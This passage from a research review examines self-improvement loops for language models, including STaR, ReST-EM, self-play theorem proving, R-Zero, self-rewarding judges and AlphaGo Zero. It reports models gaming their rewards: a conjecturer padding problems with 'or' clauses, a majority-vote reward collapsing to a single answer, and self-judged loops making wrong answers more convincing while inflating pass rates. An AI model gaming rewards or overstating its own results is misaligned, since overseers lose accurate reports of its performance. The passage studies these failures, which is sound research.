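| 13B, 64 tokens of real text | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

All six runs, including the two with 3-token prompts, ended 0.9 to 2.2 points below their starting point. This decline was slow compared with the collapse in which a model's output degenerated into a list of jackrabbits, although three rounds leave little time for a larger decline.

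Declining text quality may be the cause. When GPT-4o compared samples of the 7B model's unprompted text with samples of the original training text, it preferred the original 86 per cent of the time after one round and 98 per cent after three. Loss of variety probably isn't the cause, because finite sampling should reduce variety only negligibly over three rounds of a billion tokens each, and Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the variety of the synthetic text and the test scores.

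Filtering the text by perplexity didn't produce a gain either. The best filtered set left the 7B model at 59.9, where it had started. This is expected, because perplexity is computed from the model's own probabilities and so adds no external signal.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains in successful self-improvement come from pipelines designed by people, which add outside intelligence. This is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and never ran a well-designed pipeline on the same models. Their control experiment is also harder to interpret than it looks. A billion tokens of real text raised the 7B model to 60.6 with one corpus and 66.3 with another. The second score is surprisingly high, because the model had already trained on that corpus. Real text did not improve the 13B model (65.3 and 65.1), so at that size the evidence shows only that synthetic text was somewhat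 worse than real text.

### Keeping only the correct answers

An answer key is one of the simplest ways to bring outside information into the loop. In *STaR*, a model sees a few worked examples and writes a solution to each training problem, and the researchers keep the solutions whose final answers match the key. For the problems the model got wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then train a fresh copy of the original model on both sets of solutions, and this copy writes the solutions for the next round.

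Training on its own answers raised the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 per cent after ordinary training on the same questions. But GPT-J reached only 10.7 per cent on the school word problems of GSM8K.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) introduced ReST-EM in *Beyond Human Data* and applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models. The method samples many solutions per problem and keeps all the correct ones. Accuracy on the training problems rose almost linearly from round to round, but on new maths problems most of the gain came in the first round, and on new programming problems the second round lowered the score. The models were overfitting to the training problems. Their solutions were checked against an answer key or unit tests, but even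 a verifier that is always right can't stop a model from memorising solutions.

These papers used different models, so their results are hard to compare. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They used GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. STaR took one solution per problem and ReST-EM took ten. The table gives average accuracy over the three models and two tests, and the last row shows the researchers' own method, HSIR.

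| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

ReST-EM gained 4.7, 1.9 and 0.7 points in successive rounds. The growth in its training data slowed as well. It had an average of 44,700 training solutions in round one, 51,000 in round two and 53,600 in round three, out of about 72,000 if every attempt had succeeded. The finite-sample theory predicts this pattern.

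### Did the improver improve?

ReST-EM trains a fresh copy of the original model in each round. The second round uses solutions written by the round-one model, and the third uses solutions written by the round-two model. The training recipe and the number of attempts stay the same, so only the source of the solutions changes, which makes this very nearly a swap test. Training on the round-one model's solutions scored 1.9 points higher than training on the original model's, and using the round-two model's solutions added another 0.7 points.

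Zhong and colleagues also ran a control that rules out the possibility that later rounds help only by adding more attempts. They drew 30 solutions per problem from the starting model in a single batch and trained on the correct ones. This averaged 67.4, barely above the 67.2 that ReST-EM reached in its first round with ten solutions per problem. Three rounds of ten averaged 69.7 and beat the single batch of 30 for every model on both tests. The loop was therefore recursive in the strict sense, but only by a small margin, and the effect was weakening by the third round.

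Before the first round, Zhong and colleagues trained every model on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and ReST-EM kept those solutions in its training data throughout. To test their effect, the researchers replaced them with solutions that the 3-billion-weight model had written itself after seeing three of DeepSeek-R1's as examples. One round of ReST-EM then raised the model's MedQA score by 1.1 points, from 48.7 to 49.8. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the same round had raised it by 6.2 points, from 49.0 to 55.2. The starting scores were nearly equal, so the teacher's solutions apparently helped mainly by increasing how much the model could learn from its own answers. This result comes from one model on one test, but it suggests that much of the first-round gain comes from applying a teacher's way of reasoning to more problems.

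### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Zhong and colleagues extended the STaR and ReST-EM runs from three rounds to five for the smallest model on MedQA, because three rounds were too few to show the trend. Performance rose and then fell with both methods. The training data in later rounds must have been worse, since every round restarted from the original model, which rules out damage from repeated training on the same weights.

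They attribute this to easy problems, which yield far more correct solutions than hard ones and so come to dominate the data. More than 500 training questions got no correct solution, even from the 7-billion-weight model.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, studied the same process in models that reason about images. "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that go to those who already have them. The team ran Qwen2-VL-7B for five rounds on 7,980 visual maths problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Although the original data were balanced across the levels, 51.1 per cent of the solutions that passed the answer check came from the easiest level and almost none from the hardest.

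The imbalance grew each round. Problems the model always solved made up a growing share of the data, while those it solved in one attempt out of four dwindled. Solutions to the hardest problems also shrank by 56.5 per cent to an average of 136 tokens, making them shorter than solutions to easier problems. This is probably because many correct answers to hard problems are guesses, which need little reasoning and still pass the filter. In a related experiment, where the model corrected its failed attempts, discarding solutions without reasoning raised the average score from 42.9 to 44.2.

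Sampling more answers doesn't fix this. In the first round, the run with 16 attempts per problem scored almost 4 points higher than the run with 4, but by the fifth round it was 0.4 points behind. Extra attempts at every problem mostly produce more solutions to the easy ones.

Guo and colleagues therefore tried four ways of rebalancing the data. One capped the number of solutions per problem, and another repeated the solutions to hard problems until every problem counted equally. The other two drew extra attempts at hard problems, either from scratch or from partway through a correct solution. On Qwen2-VL-7B with 16 attempts, the ordinary loop raised the average over three tests from 31.2 to 41.4, and starting partway through correct solutions raised it to 43.9. Rebalancing beat the ordinary loop in 14 of 16 comparisons across two models and two sampling budgets. Both exceptions were on InternVL2.5-4B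 with 16 attempts.

HSIR addresses the problem by reusing failed attempts. If a wrong solution mentions the right answer, HSIR cuts the solution off there and asks the model for its final answer. It also discards repetitive correct solutions, which it detects from the model's internal activity. In the five-round run, HSIR kept improving by smaller and smaller amounts, while STaR and ReST-EM declined. Zhong and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign of an upper bound.

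On a multiple-choice test, the rescue can reward a lucky guess. In the paper's example, the model wavers between options C and D, and the program stops it just after it writes "perhaps the answer is D", which happens to be correct. This adds a solution to a hard question, but the model learns to stop at a lucky moment as much as it learns medicine. Both kinds of rebalancing seem to postpone the plateau and raise it by a few points, but neither paper's experiments ran long enough to show that rebalancing removes the plateau.

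### Starting from the answer

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has largely replaced STaR-style rounds. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, a program marks them, and training immediately makes the better attempts more probable, so each step works like a very small round. GRPO, a common version, scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. After such training on the practice problems of GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition-style questions), Qwen2.5-7B still failed 8.8 per cent of those in GSM8K and 22.0 per cent of those in MATH.

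In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. They gave the model each problem with its answer and asked for the reasoning that connects them. They kept a chain of reasoning only if the model could use it to reach the right answer. They first trained the model with the whole chain in view, then removed one step at a time from the end until the model had to solve the problem from the question alone.

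Three models that had already been through GRPO went through three rounds of this. The scores are averages over six maths tests.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

All three peaked in round two. Liu, Li and colleagues found that the loop ran out of usable reasoning. On some problems the model rejected the answer it had been given, or attached it to an argument that led to a different one. This reasoning was either filtered out or useless as guidance. About a tenth of the problems that stayed unsolved had wrong answers in the key, so the model could have reached those answers only by making a mistake. Seeing the answer also didn't help when a problem required knowledge the model had never acquired.

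The gains are more doubtful than the plateau. Two of the six tests are very small, with 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 40 in AMC 2023, yet each counts for a sixth of the average. R1-Qwen-1.5B's average rose by 3.1 points, of which 1.7 came from solving four more AMC problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved three more problems on each small test, which added 2.9 points to its average, more than its total gain of 2.3. Over the same two rounds, it got slightly worse on GSM8K and lost 3.2 points on MATH, the two tests closest to its training problems. The headline results also come from round two, which scored best on these same tests, so they are closer to development scores than to an independent evaluation.

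The gains were far larger on the training problems. R1-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy rose from 55.7 to 87.8 per cent on the MATH training set, but only from 89.4 to 89.7 per cent on the MATH test set. This looks like severe overfitting, but the two scores were probably measured under different conditions, because a model should not start 34 points lower on problems it has practised than on new ones from the same source. If so, some of the training-set gain is an artefact.

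### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when each had one attempt, but the original models solved more when each had hundreds. Liu, Li and colleagues summarise the view that training adds no new abilities: such training is limited by what the base model can do because it only makes rewarded answers more likely.

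A small example shows how sharpening can make the curves cross. Suppose an untrained model solves each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time. One attempt at each solves about 5 problems, and 100 attempts at each solve about 99. Training then raises the success rate to 90 per cent on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. One attempt at each now solves about 54 problems, but no number of attempts will solve more than 60.

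This would limit a loop, because the next round can only learn from problems that have been solved. But pass@k at large k tends to overstate ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 23 per cent of them right at least once in 256 attempts. An untrained model that guesses more sensibly would do better still. Some of the problems that training appears to "lose" may never have been solved by reasoning, and checking this requires reading the solutions.

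Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks the trained model outperformed the original at every k they tested, and it solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. Training helped most where the original was weak. On some maths tests, where the original was already strong, the advantage shrank or reversed at large k, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

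The two results are therefore less contradictory than their titles suggest. Training that concentrates on a familiar skill mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while long training on unfamiliar tasks can produce solutions that the original model would not find in any practical number of attempts. EvoCoT is sometimes relevant to this argument because it trains on "previously unsolved" problems, but eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that has a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row about 66 per cent of the time.

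A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a literal sense training never adds an answer that wasn't there. In practice, though, a loop is limited by how many attempts it can make. A loop that makes ten attempts will almost never find a solution that turns up once in a million. If three rounds of training raise that rate to one in ten, the loop has made a gain that slightly more sampling could not have achieved.

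Comparisons between one large batch and several rounds test this. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, training in several rounds gave better results in both maths and medicine. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on InternVL2.5-4B. The model made either 40 attempts per problem at once or 8 in each of five rounds, and was trained on the correct solutions. The average score was 49.7 with rounds and 48.1 with a single batch. However, nearly all of that gain came from problems like those in training, where the scores were 65.0 and 59.1. On one outside test the two methods were about equal, and on the other the single batch was ahead by 1.7 points.

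### When one score rises and others fall

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) introduced the term "self-improvement reversal" for loops in which single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rises while the variety of solutions and performance on unfamiliar problems fall. A researcher who tracks only pass@1 would miss these declines and keep the loop running.

Zhong and colleagues recently trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using IRPO, a method that learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions. After each round they also tested the model on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The GSM8K score was almost flat, at 91.4, 92.0 and 91.9 per cent, while the MedQA score fell from 52.6 to 48.4 and then 41.3 per cent.

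It is unclear whether the model lost any medical knowledge. GSM8K answers are numbers and MedQA answers are letters, and the grader marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in the required form. Two rounds of training on arithmetic may have damaged the model's ability to answer with a letter more than its medical knowledge. The result is the same for a user, but a format problem would be easy to fix.

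The same kind of training on data selected by HSIR left the MedQA score at about 53.5 throughout. In a second test, Zhong and colleagues trained on MedQA and tested on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. HSIR's score rose from 28.8 to 34.6 over the three rounds. IRPO's fell from 23.7 to 22.5, but that decline means very little because guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25. Whether a model trained on its own answers suffers a reversal therefore depends on which answers go into the training set, and detecting one requires a test from outside the loop's own subject.

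### Short runs on small models

Most of the round-by-round evidence comes from three to five rounds of training models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The tables give no error bars, although many of the changes used to judge whether a run has plateaued are under a point. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 1.4 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of that noise, but a third-round change of half a point is still too small to distinguish a plateau from slow growth. The rise and fall over five rounds is more convincing because it appeared with both STaR and ReST-EM, though only for one small model on one test.

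It is also unclear whether a model a hundred times larger would gain more or less, because EvoCoT and ReST-EM showed opposite trends. In EvoCoT, the stronger models gained the most, and Liu, Li and colleagues argue that a model must already reason well to write explanations worth learning from. Three rounds of ReST-EM added an average of 9.3 points across both tests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 8.2 to the middle one and 4.4 to the largest, which had started highest and had the least left to gain.

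The most serious limitation is the fixed set of problems. Each loop with an answer key reused the same few thousand questions in every round, so a plateau could mean either that the model has reached its limit or that it has learned all it can from those questions. An experimenter would have to keep supplying new problems to tell which.

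## Experiments in which the model sets its own problems or grades its own answers

A loop can keep supplying new problems by having the model write them, and it can do without an answer key by having the model grade its own answers. A model that writes its own problems may write useless ones, but a proof checker or a code interpreter can still reject every wrong answer. If the model also does the grading, the loop gets no external signal, and the model can mark wrong answers as correct.

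### Self-made problems with an outside check

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) predicted that a fixed set of problems would cause a plateau. It described two automated provers competing to prove the most statements from a list of 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The provers would improve until they could prove the 100 theorems and then stop improving, because no small change to a prover would bring it measurably closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture. The paper proposed to avoid this by making the invention of intermediate statements part of the game.

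Earlier theorem-proving systems alternated between writing proofs and training on the correct ones, and they levelled off quickly because correct proofs were scarce. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) built a language-model loop that adds a conjecturer, which writes new theorems for the prover to attempt. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes the target difficulty for these conjectures as just beyond the prover's current ability. A proof checker keeps wrong proofs out of the training data, but nothing similar tests whether a conjecture is worth proving. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on a few topics even when the statements that prompted them were diverse.

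Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show when such a loop could keep growing. They model theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked, and the conjecturer moves along the links at random. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially. Suppose every set of proved theorems borders on at least a fifth as many unproved ones, and the prover masters those neighbours in each round. Then 1,000 theorems become more than 6,000 after ten rounds. If a few very hard theorems separated the proved theorems from the rest, growth would stop there. The number of proved theorems is a poor measure of mathematical progress, because a conjecturer can keep adding pointless variants. Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity and a conjecturer that tries to increase it.

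*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a code interpreter as an outside check. The model writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then works out the program, the input or the output from the other two. Wang and colleagues reran this method on two Qwen3 models. The average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 46.5 for the model with 4 billion weights and from 49.3 to 52.7 for the one with 8 billion. This is some evidence of transfer, since the models trained on programming problems and were tested on maths.

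### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer loop to find out why these methods level off. Their targets were 3,323 theorems in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Separate copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model already good at Lean, served as solver and conjecturer. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem it had not yet solved, the conjecturer wrote one related but easier problem, and the solver made eight attempts at that too.

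The conjecturer's basic reward was one minus the solver's success rate. The conjecturer earned nothing for problems that the solver never solved or for the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. A problem solved once in eight attempts earned 7/8, and one solved four times earned at most 1/2. This reward was meant to encourage problems at the edge of the solver's ability, but it did not distinguish them from problems that were hard because they were badly written.

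With only this reward, the conjecturer eventually began writing long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Over 80 per cent of its problems came to have "or" conclusions, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so such a problem can be tedious to read without requiring new mathematics. The solver had more solvable problems to train on, yet it solved fewer of the target theorems. The change came after about 4 million attempts, roughly 100 rounds into the run, so an experiment lasting three or five rounds would have missed it.

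To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a frozen copy of the same model that scores each new problem for its relevance to the target theorem and the simplicity of its wording. Multiplying the two rewards kept the problems close to the original theorems in length and form.

The solver was a second cause of stalling. When the researchers trained it with CISPO, a method that scores each attempt against others at the same problem, its answers lost almost all their variety. It then solved each problem either every time or never, and in both cases the conjecturer received no reward and so could not learn. The loop did no better than CISPO without self-made problems. The researchers avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half its attempts.

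With both changes, the loop took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the predicted plateau of the best ordinary reinforcement learning run. It solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary run never solved, although it made about twice as many attempts in total. By 6.3 million attempts it had solved more theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger. That comparison favours the small model, which had attempted each theorem more than a thousand times and trained on its successes, while the large one had four attempts at each.

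The loop still seems to be heading for a plateau. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 67.1 per cent, which would leave about a third of the theorems unsolved. A theorem counts as solved permanently after one success, so the score cannot fall even if the solver can no longer prove it. Bailey and colleagues also measured the success rate within eight fresh attempts, which rose steadily, so forgetting was probably not a serious problem.

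People also shaped this loop. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a long test, read the problems it produced, and rewrote the guide's instructions to mark down the flaws they noticed. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to give its scores in the right format. The guide stayed fixed for the rest of the run. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems would need a guide that learns, because the useful stepping-stone problems would change as the solver improved.

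### A vote as the answer key

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote. At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. With longer training, the model began to give the same answer to every question, which earned the full reward because its answers always agreed, and its accuracy suddenly collapsed.

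The simple theory of majority-vote sharpening doesn't predict this collapse because it treats each problem separately. In practice, always answering "1" matches the majority vote on every question, even though nearly all of those answers would be marked wrong against an answer key.

*R-Zero* (2025) does without both human-written problems and an outside verifier. A questioner writes maths problems and a solver answers each one several times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the questioner's reward before a penalty for near-duplicates is

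$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is highest when half the answers agree. If nine out of ten agree, it falls to 0.2. The loop then keeps the questions on which close to half the answers agree and trains the solver to give the most common answer to each.

The questioner gets the most reward for problems hard enough to leave the solver very unsure, and the vote is unreliable on those problems. Suppose half the solver's answers to one question agree on the right number, and half its answers to another agree on a wrong number. The questioner gets the same reward for both questions, and training reinforces both answers equally.

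R-Zero nevertheless produced larger gains in maths than Absolute Zero when Wang and colleagues ran both, raising the average to 48.9 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 54.7 for the larger one. Practising maths probably mattered more for these tests than having a perfect check on answers about code. Some of the gain may also come from learning to follow instructions and present answers, because these were base models, which have had no previous training in answering questions in a required format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, R-Zero raised the smaller model's score from 37.2 to 51.4 per cent, and a model is unlikely to learn that much law or biology by setting itself maths problems.

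### When new rounds add nothing new

Wang and colleagues use learnable information gain as their signal for when to stop a loop. They train Pythia-160M, a very small language model, for one pass over a round's questions and answers as plain text. They then measure its average negative log-probability per token, which is higher when it predicts worse, on the text of that round and of the next one. The gain is the new text's score minus the old text's, so scores of 1.5 and 1.2 give a gain of 0.3. A gain near zero means that the new text is about as predictable as the old. The extra computation is about 2 per cent for the 8-billion-weight model.

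The 15-round run in which information gain stopped in round three used R-Zero and the smaller Qwen3 model. At five points in that run, Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of the same 500 held-out problems.

| Round | Accuracy per attempt (pass@1) | Solved in eight attempts (pass@8) | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
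| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Wang and colleagues date the decline from round nine, but accuracy was already 4.7 points below its peak by round eight. They attribute the decline to repeated training on answers the model already favours, which makes its solutions less varied. This is only part of the explanation, because narrowing alone would have lowered pass@8 while accuracy per attempt held steady or rose, as in the sharpening example. Here both fell, so wrong answers must have displaced right ones on many problems. The loss of variety is also smaller than it looks. The average number of correct attempts out of eight dropped from 3.4 in round four to 2.3 in round 15, which alone accounts for more than half of the fall in the number of different correct solutions.

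It is somewhat unclear how much mathematical ability the model lost. Even at its best, it solved 43 per cent of these MATH problems, whereas the untrained model scored 68 per cent on MATH in the paper's main comparison. The test in the long training run accepted only exact matches with the official answer, so the two tests probably graded answers differently. If so, a change in how the model wrote its answers could have contributed to the decline.

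The pattern extends beyond R-Zero. Wang and colleagues tracked six methods for 15 rounds on the same model, and accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined in all of them. The information gain fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping each run after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3 per cent, compared with 39.0 without stopping and about 47.2 for the best round chosen in hindsight. The six methods included STaR and Absolute Zero, which use outside checks on their answers, so a reliable verifier doesn't prevent this decline if the loop keeps returning to the same kinds of problem.

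### Errors that become more convincing

Many tasks have no short answer to vote on. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write several responses to each prompt and grade them. Training made the high-scoring responses more likely than the low-scoring ones, and the updated model wrote and graded the next set. Each round can also favour responses that exploit mistakes in the grading.

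Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers that can be used to check how often the judge is right. In each round, Qwen3-4B gave four answers to each of 128 questions, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy near 20 per cent.

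After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy had fallen from 21 to 20 per cent. The original judge accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers at the start and 91 per cent of the wrong answers the trained model wrote. The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the old ones and neatly laid out, with no impressive language as padding, but their arithmetic was wrong. Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result.

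Zhou also replaced the judge with the answer key and left the rest of the loop unchanged. The inflated pass rate disappeared, which shows that training on the judge's verdicts had caused it. But accuracy rose by only 3 points, so the model could improve only a little in such a short run, even with a perfect verifier. The experiment is strong evidence that a loop's own scores can rise without real progress, but weaker evidence about how much real progress a bad judge prevents.

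The false gain depends heavily on how often the model is wrong, because a judge can overstate accuracy only by passing wrong answers. If 15 per cent of answers are wrong, it can overstate accuracy by at most 15 points. When Zhou let Qwen3 models reason before answering, they got 76 to 88 per cent of the problems right, and the judge's pass rate exceeded their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. The gain also depends on chance. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

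A model can overrate its own answers more and more even without training. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each coding problem and choose the best one itself. The model overstated the success rate by 20 percentage points when it had one program to choose from, and by 59 when it had 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the real tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar result for MASS, a system in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Other models judged that MASS had improved, but its scores were flat on two benchmarks that used automated tests.

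### Loops that improve without an answer key

Some loops keep improving when models train on their own answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with small models that could add numbers of up to ten digits. They had the models answer slightly longer sums, added those answers to the training data, and repeated the process with still longer sums. The models eventually added numbers of 100 digits with no sign of levelling off. For harder tasks, the researchers used simple filters to remove suspicious answers, such as those that were too short or on which several models disagreed.

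In all their tasks, which also included copying strings and solving mazes, the same short procedure works at every size, so a model that has learned to carry a digit correctly needs no new method for a longer sum. The researchers can increase the difficulty in small steps, and they know in advance which problems are slightly harder. Many errors are also easy to detect without knowing the answer. A dropped digit makes the answer too short, and independent slips in a long sum usually lead to different wrong answers, so a vote among several answers removes them.

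School word problems and Lean theorems mostly lack these properties. A harder theorem may need an idea that appears in none of the easier ones, and a model that misunderstands a word problem can give the same wrong answer every time. Lee and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a loop without an outside verifier can avoid a plateau for many rounds, but only when people have chosen a task whose difficulty can be increased in suitable steps. In R-Zero and Absolute Zero, the model also has to create this progression of difficulty.

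### How much the remedies help

Researchers have tried to improve the problems, the data and the judges. The table shows the measured effects of several such changes. The rows use different scales, so they can't be ranked directly.

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide that scores self-made theorems | Predicted limit on targets solved | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| Stopping when the information gain runs out | Average of seven maths tests | 50.2 | 52.5 |
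| Giving unfamiliar material more weight | Average of seven maths tests | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| Adding external problems after stopping | Average of seven maths tests | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Requiring three model families to agree | Wrong answers accepted | 91% | 55% |
| Making the judge answer first | Wrong answers accepted | 72% | 1% |

The guide's effect is surprisingly small given how badly the problems degenerated without it. Its advantage of 1.6 points is not much larger than the 1.1 points by which the predicted limit changed when Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to parts of the data. When they removed the guide, most of the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning remained, as long as the conjecturer still saw an unsolved theorem each time it wrote a problem. When they removed the theorem as well, the conjecturer still wrote many difficult problems, but the loop did no better than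 ordinary reinforcement learning. Harder problems therefore help only if they also lead towards something the solver can't yet do.

Bailey and colleagues also tried leaving the conjecturer untrained, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does, so it could not learn to exploit its reward. This approach did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than training the conjecturer without a guide, because the solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problem that a fixed conjecturer could write.

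External problems also helped more when they were chosen to resemble those the model was getting wrong. Wang and colleagues stopped the loop when its information gain ran out and then added problems from outside. To choose them, they trained one small language model on the pairs the solver had got right and another on the pairs it had got wrong. A new problem qualified if the second model predicted it better than the first, which suggests that it resembles the solver's failures. Selecting by this comparison alone worked better at every budget than selecting at random, by difficulty or by novelty. The result concerns ready-made problems, so it doesn't show how much it would help to write new questions from real documents, as some self-play methods do.

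The gains on the maths tests are averages over five training runs, which makes them more reliable than many results in this field. But a difference of one point may still mean little, because the method scored 50.2 with both the stopping rule and the weighting removed, which should make it almost identical to R-Zero, and R-Zero scored 48.9. The stopping rule only keeps the loop from losing what it has gained and adds no new ability.

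Separate judges are of limited help because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Zhou asked Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to judge the answers from the Qwen3-4B loop and accepted an answer only if all three approved. The panel still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers in the run shown in the table, and an average of 65 per cent over three runs. When Zhou used the panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

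Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing had a much larger effect. Zhou found that it then accepted 1 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when it was told to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if uncertain. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. Training on those verdicts produced no inflation in three runs, though accuracy stayed flat.

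Making the judge answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. In Zhou's maths experiment, the judge solved 93 per cent of the questions, so its answers were almost as good as an answer key. The same model solved about 20 per cent when it had to answer without reasoning. If the writer and judge were equally able, comparing their answers would only show whether two samples agreed, and the judge would accept any mistake that both tended to make. On programming problems with 16 candidates, making the judge answer first reduced the overestimate of an 8-billion-weight judge from 38 to 23 points. It raised the overestimate of a 1.7-billion-weight judge from 59 to 64 points, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

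## Self-play in board and video games

The rules of Go and chess settle who won, so a self-improvement loop never has to rely on a fallible judge. Each game leads to positions that neither player has seen before, which gives the loop a steady supply of new problems. Some of the longest-running loops are therefore game programs that learn by playing against themselves. They have improved much more than models trained on a fixed set of maths problems, but one of the strongest, a Go program, lost to opponents that amateurs can beat.

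### How search teaches the network

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It was given only the rules and started by playing random moves.

Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search begins with the moves the network favours and shifts towards those that lead to good positions. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40 per cent and another 10 per cent, but the second keeps leading to winning positions. If the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations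 on the second move, it then gives that move a probability of 75 per cent.

The program plays whole games against itself this way, choosing moves by the search's probabilities, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. For each move $a$, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability and $p_a$ is the network's. The last term discourages large weights. In the example, the network learns to give the second move a probability closer to 75 per cent without searching. The next search starts from this better guess, so it can look further along promising lines. Each round adds only a little strength, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, but the gains compound.

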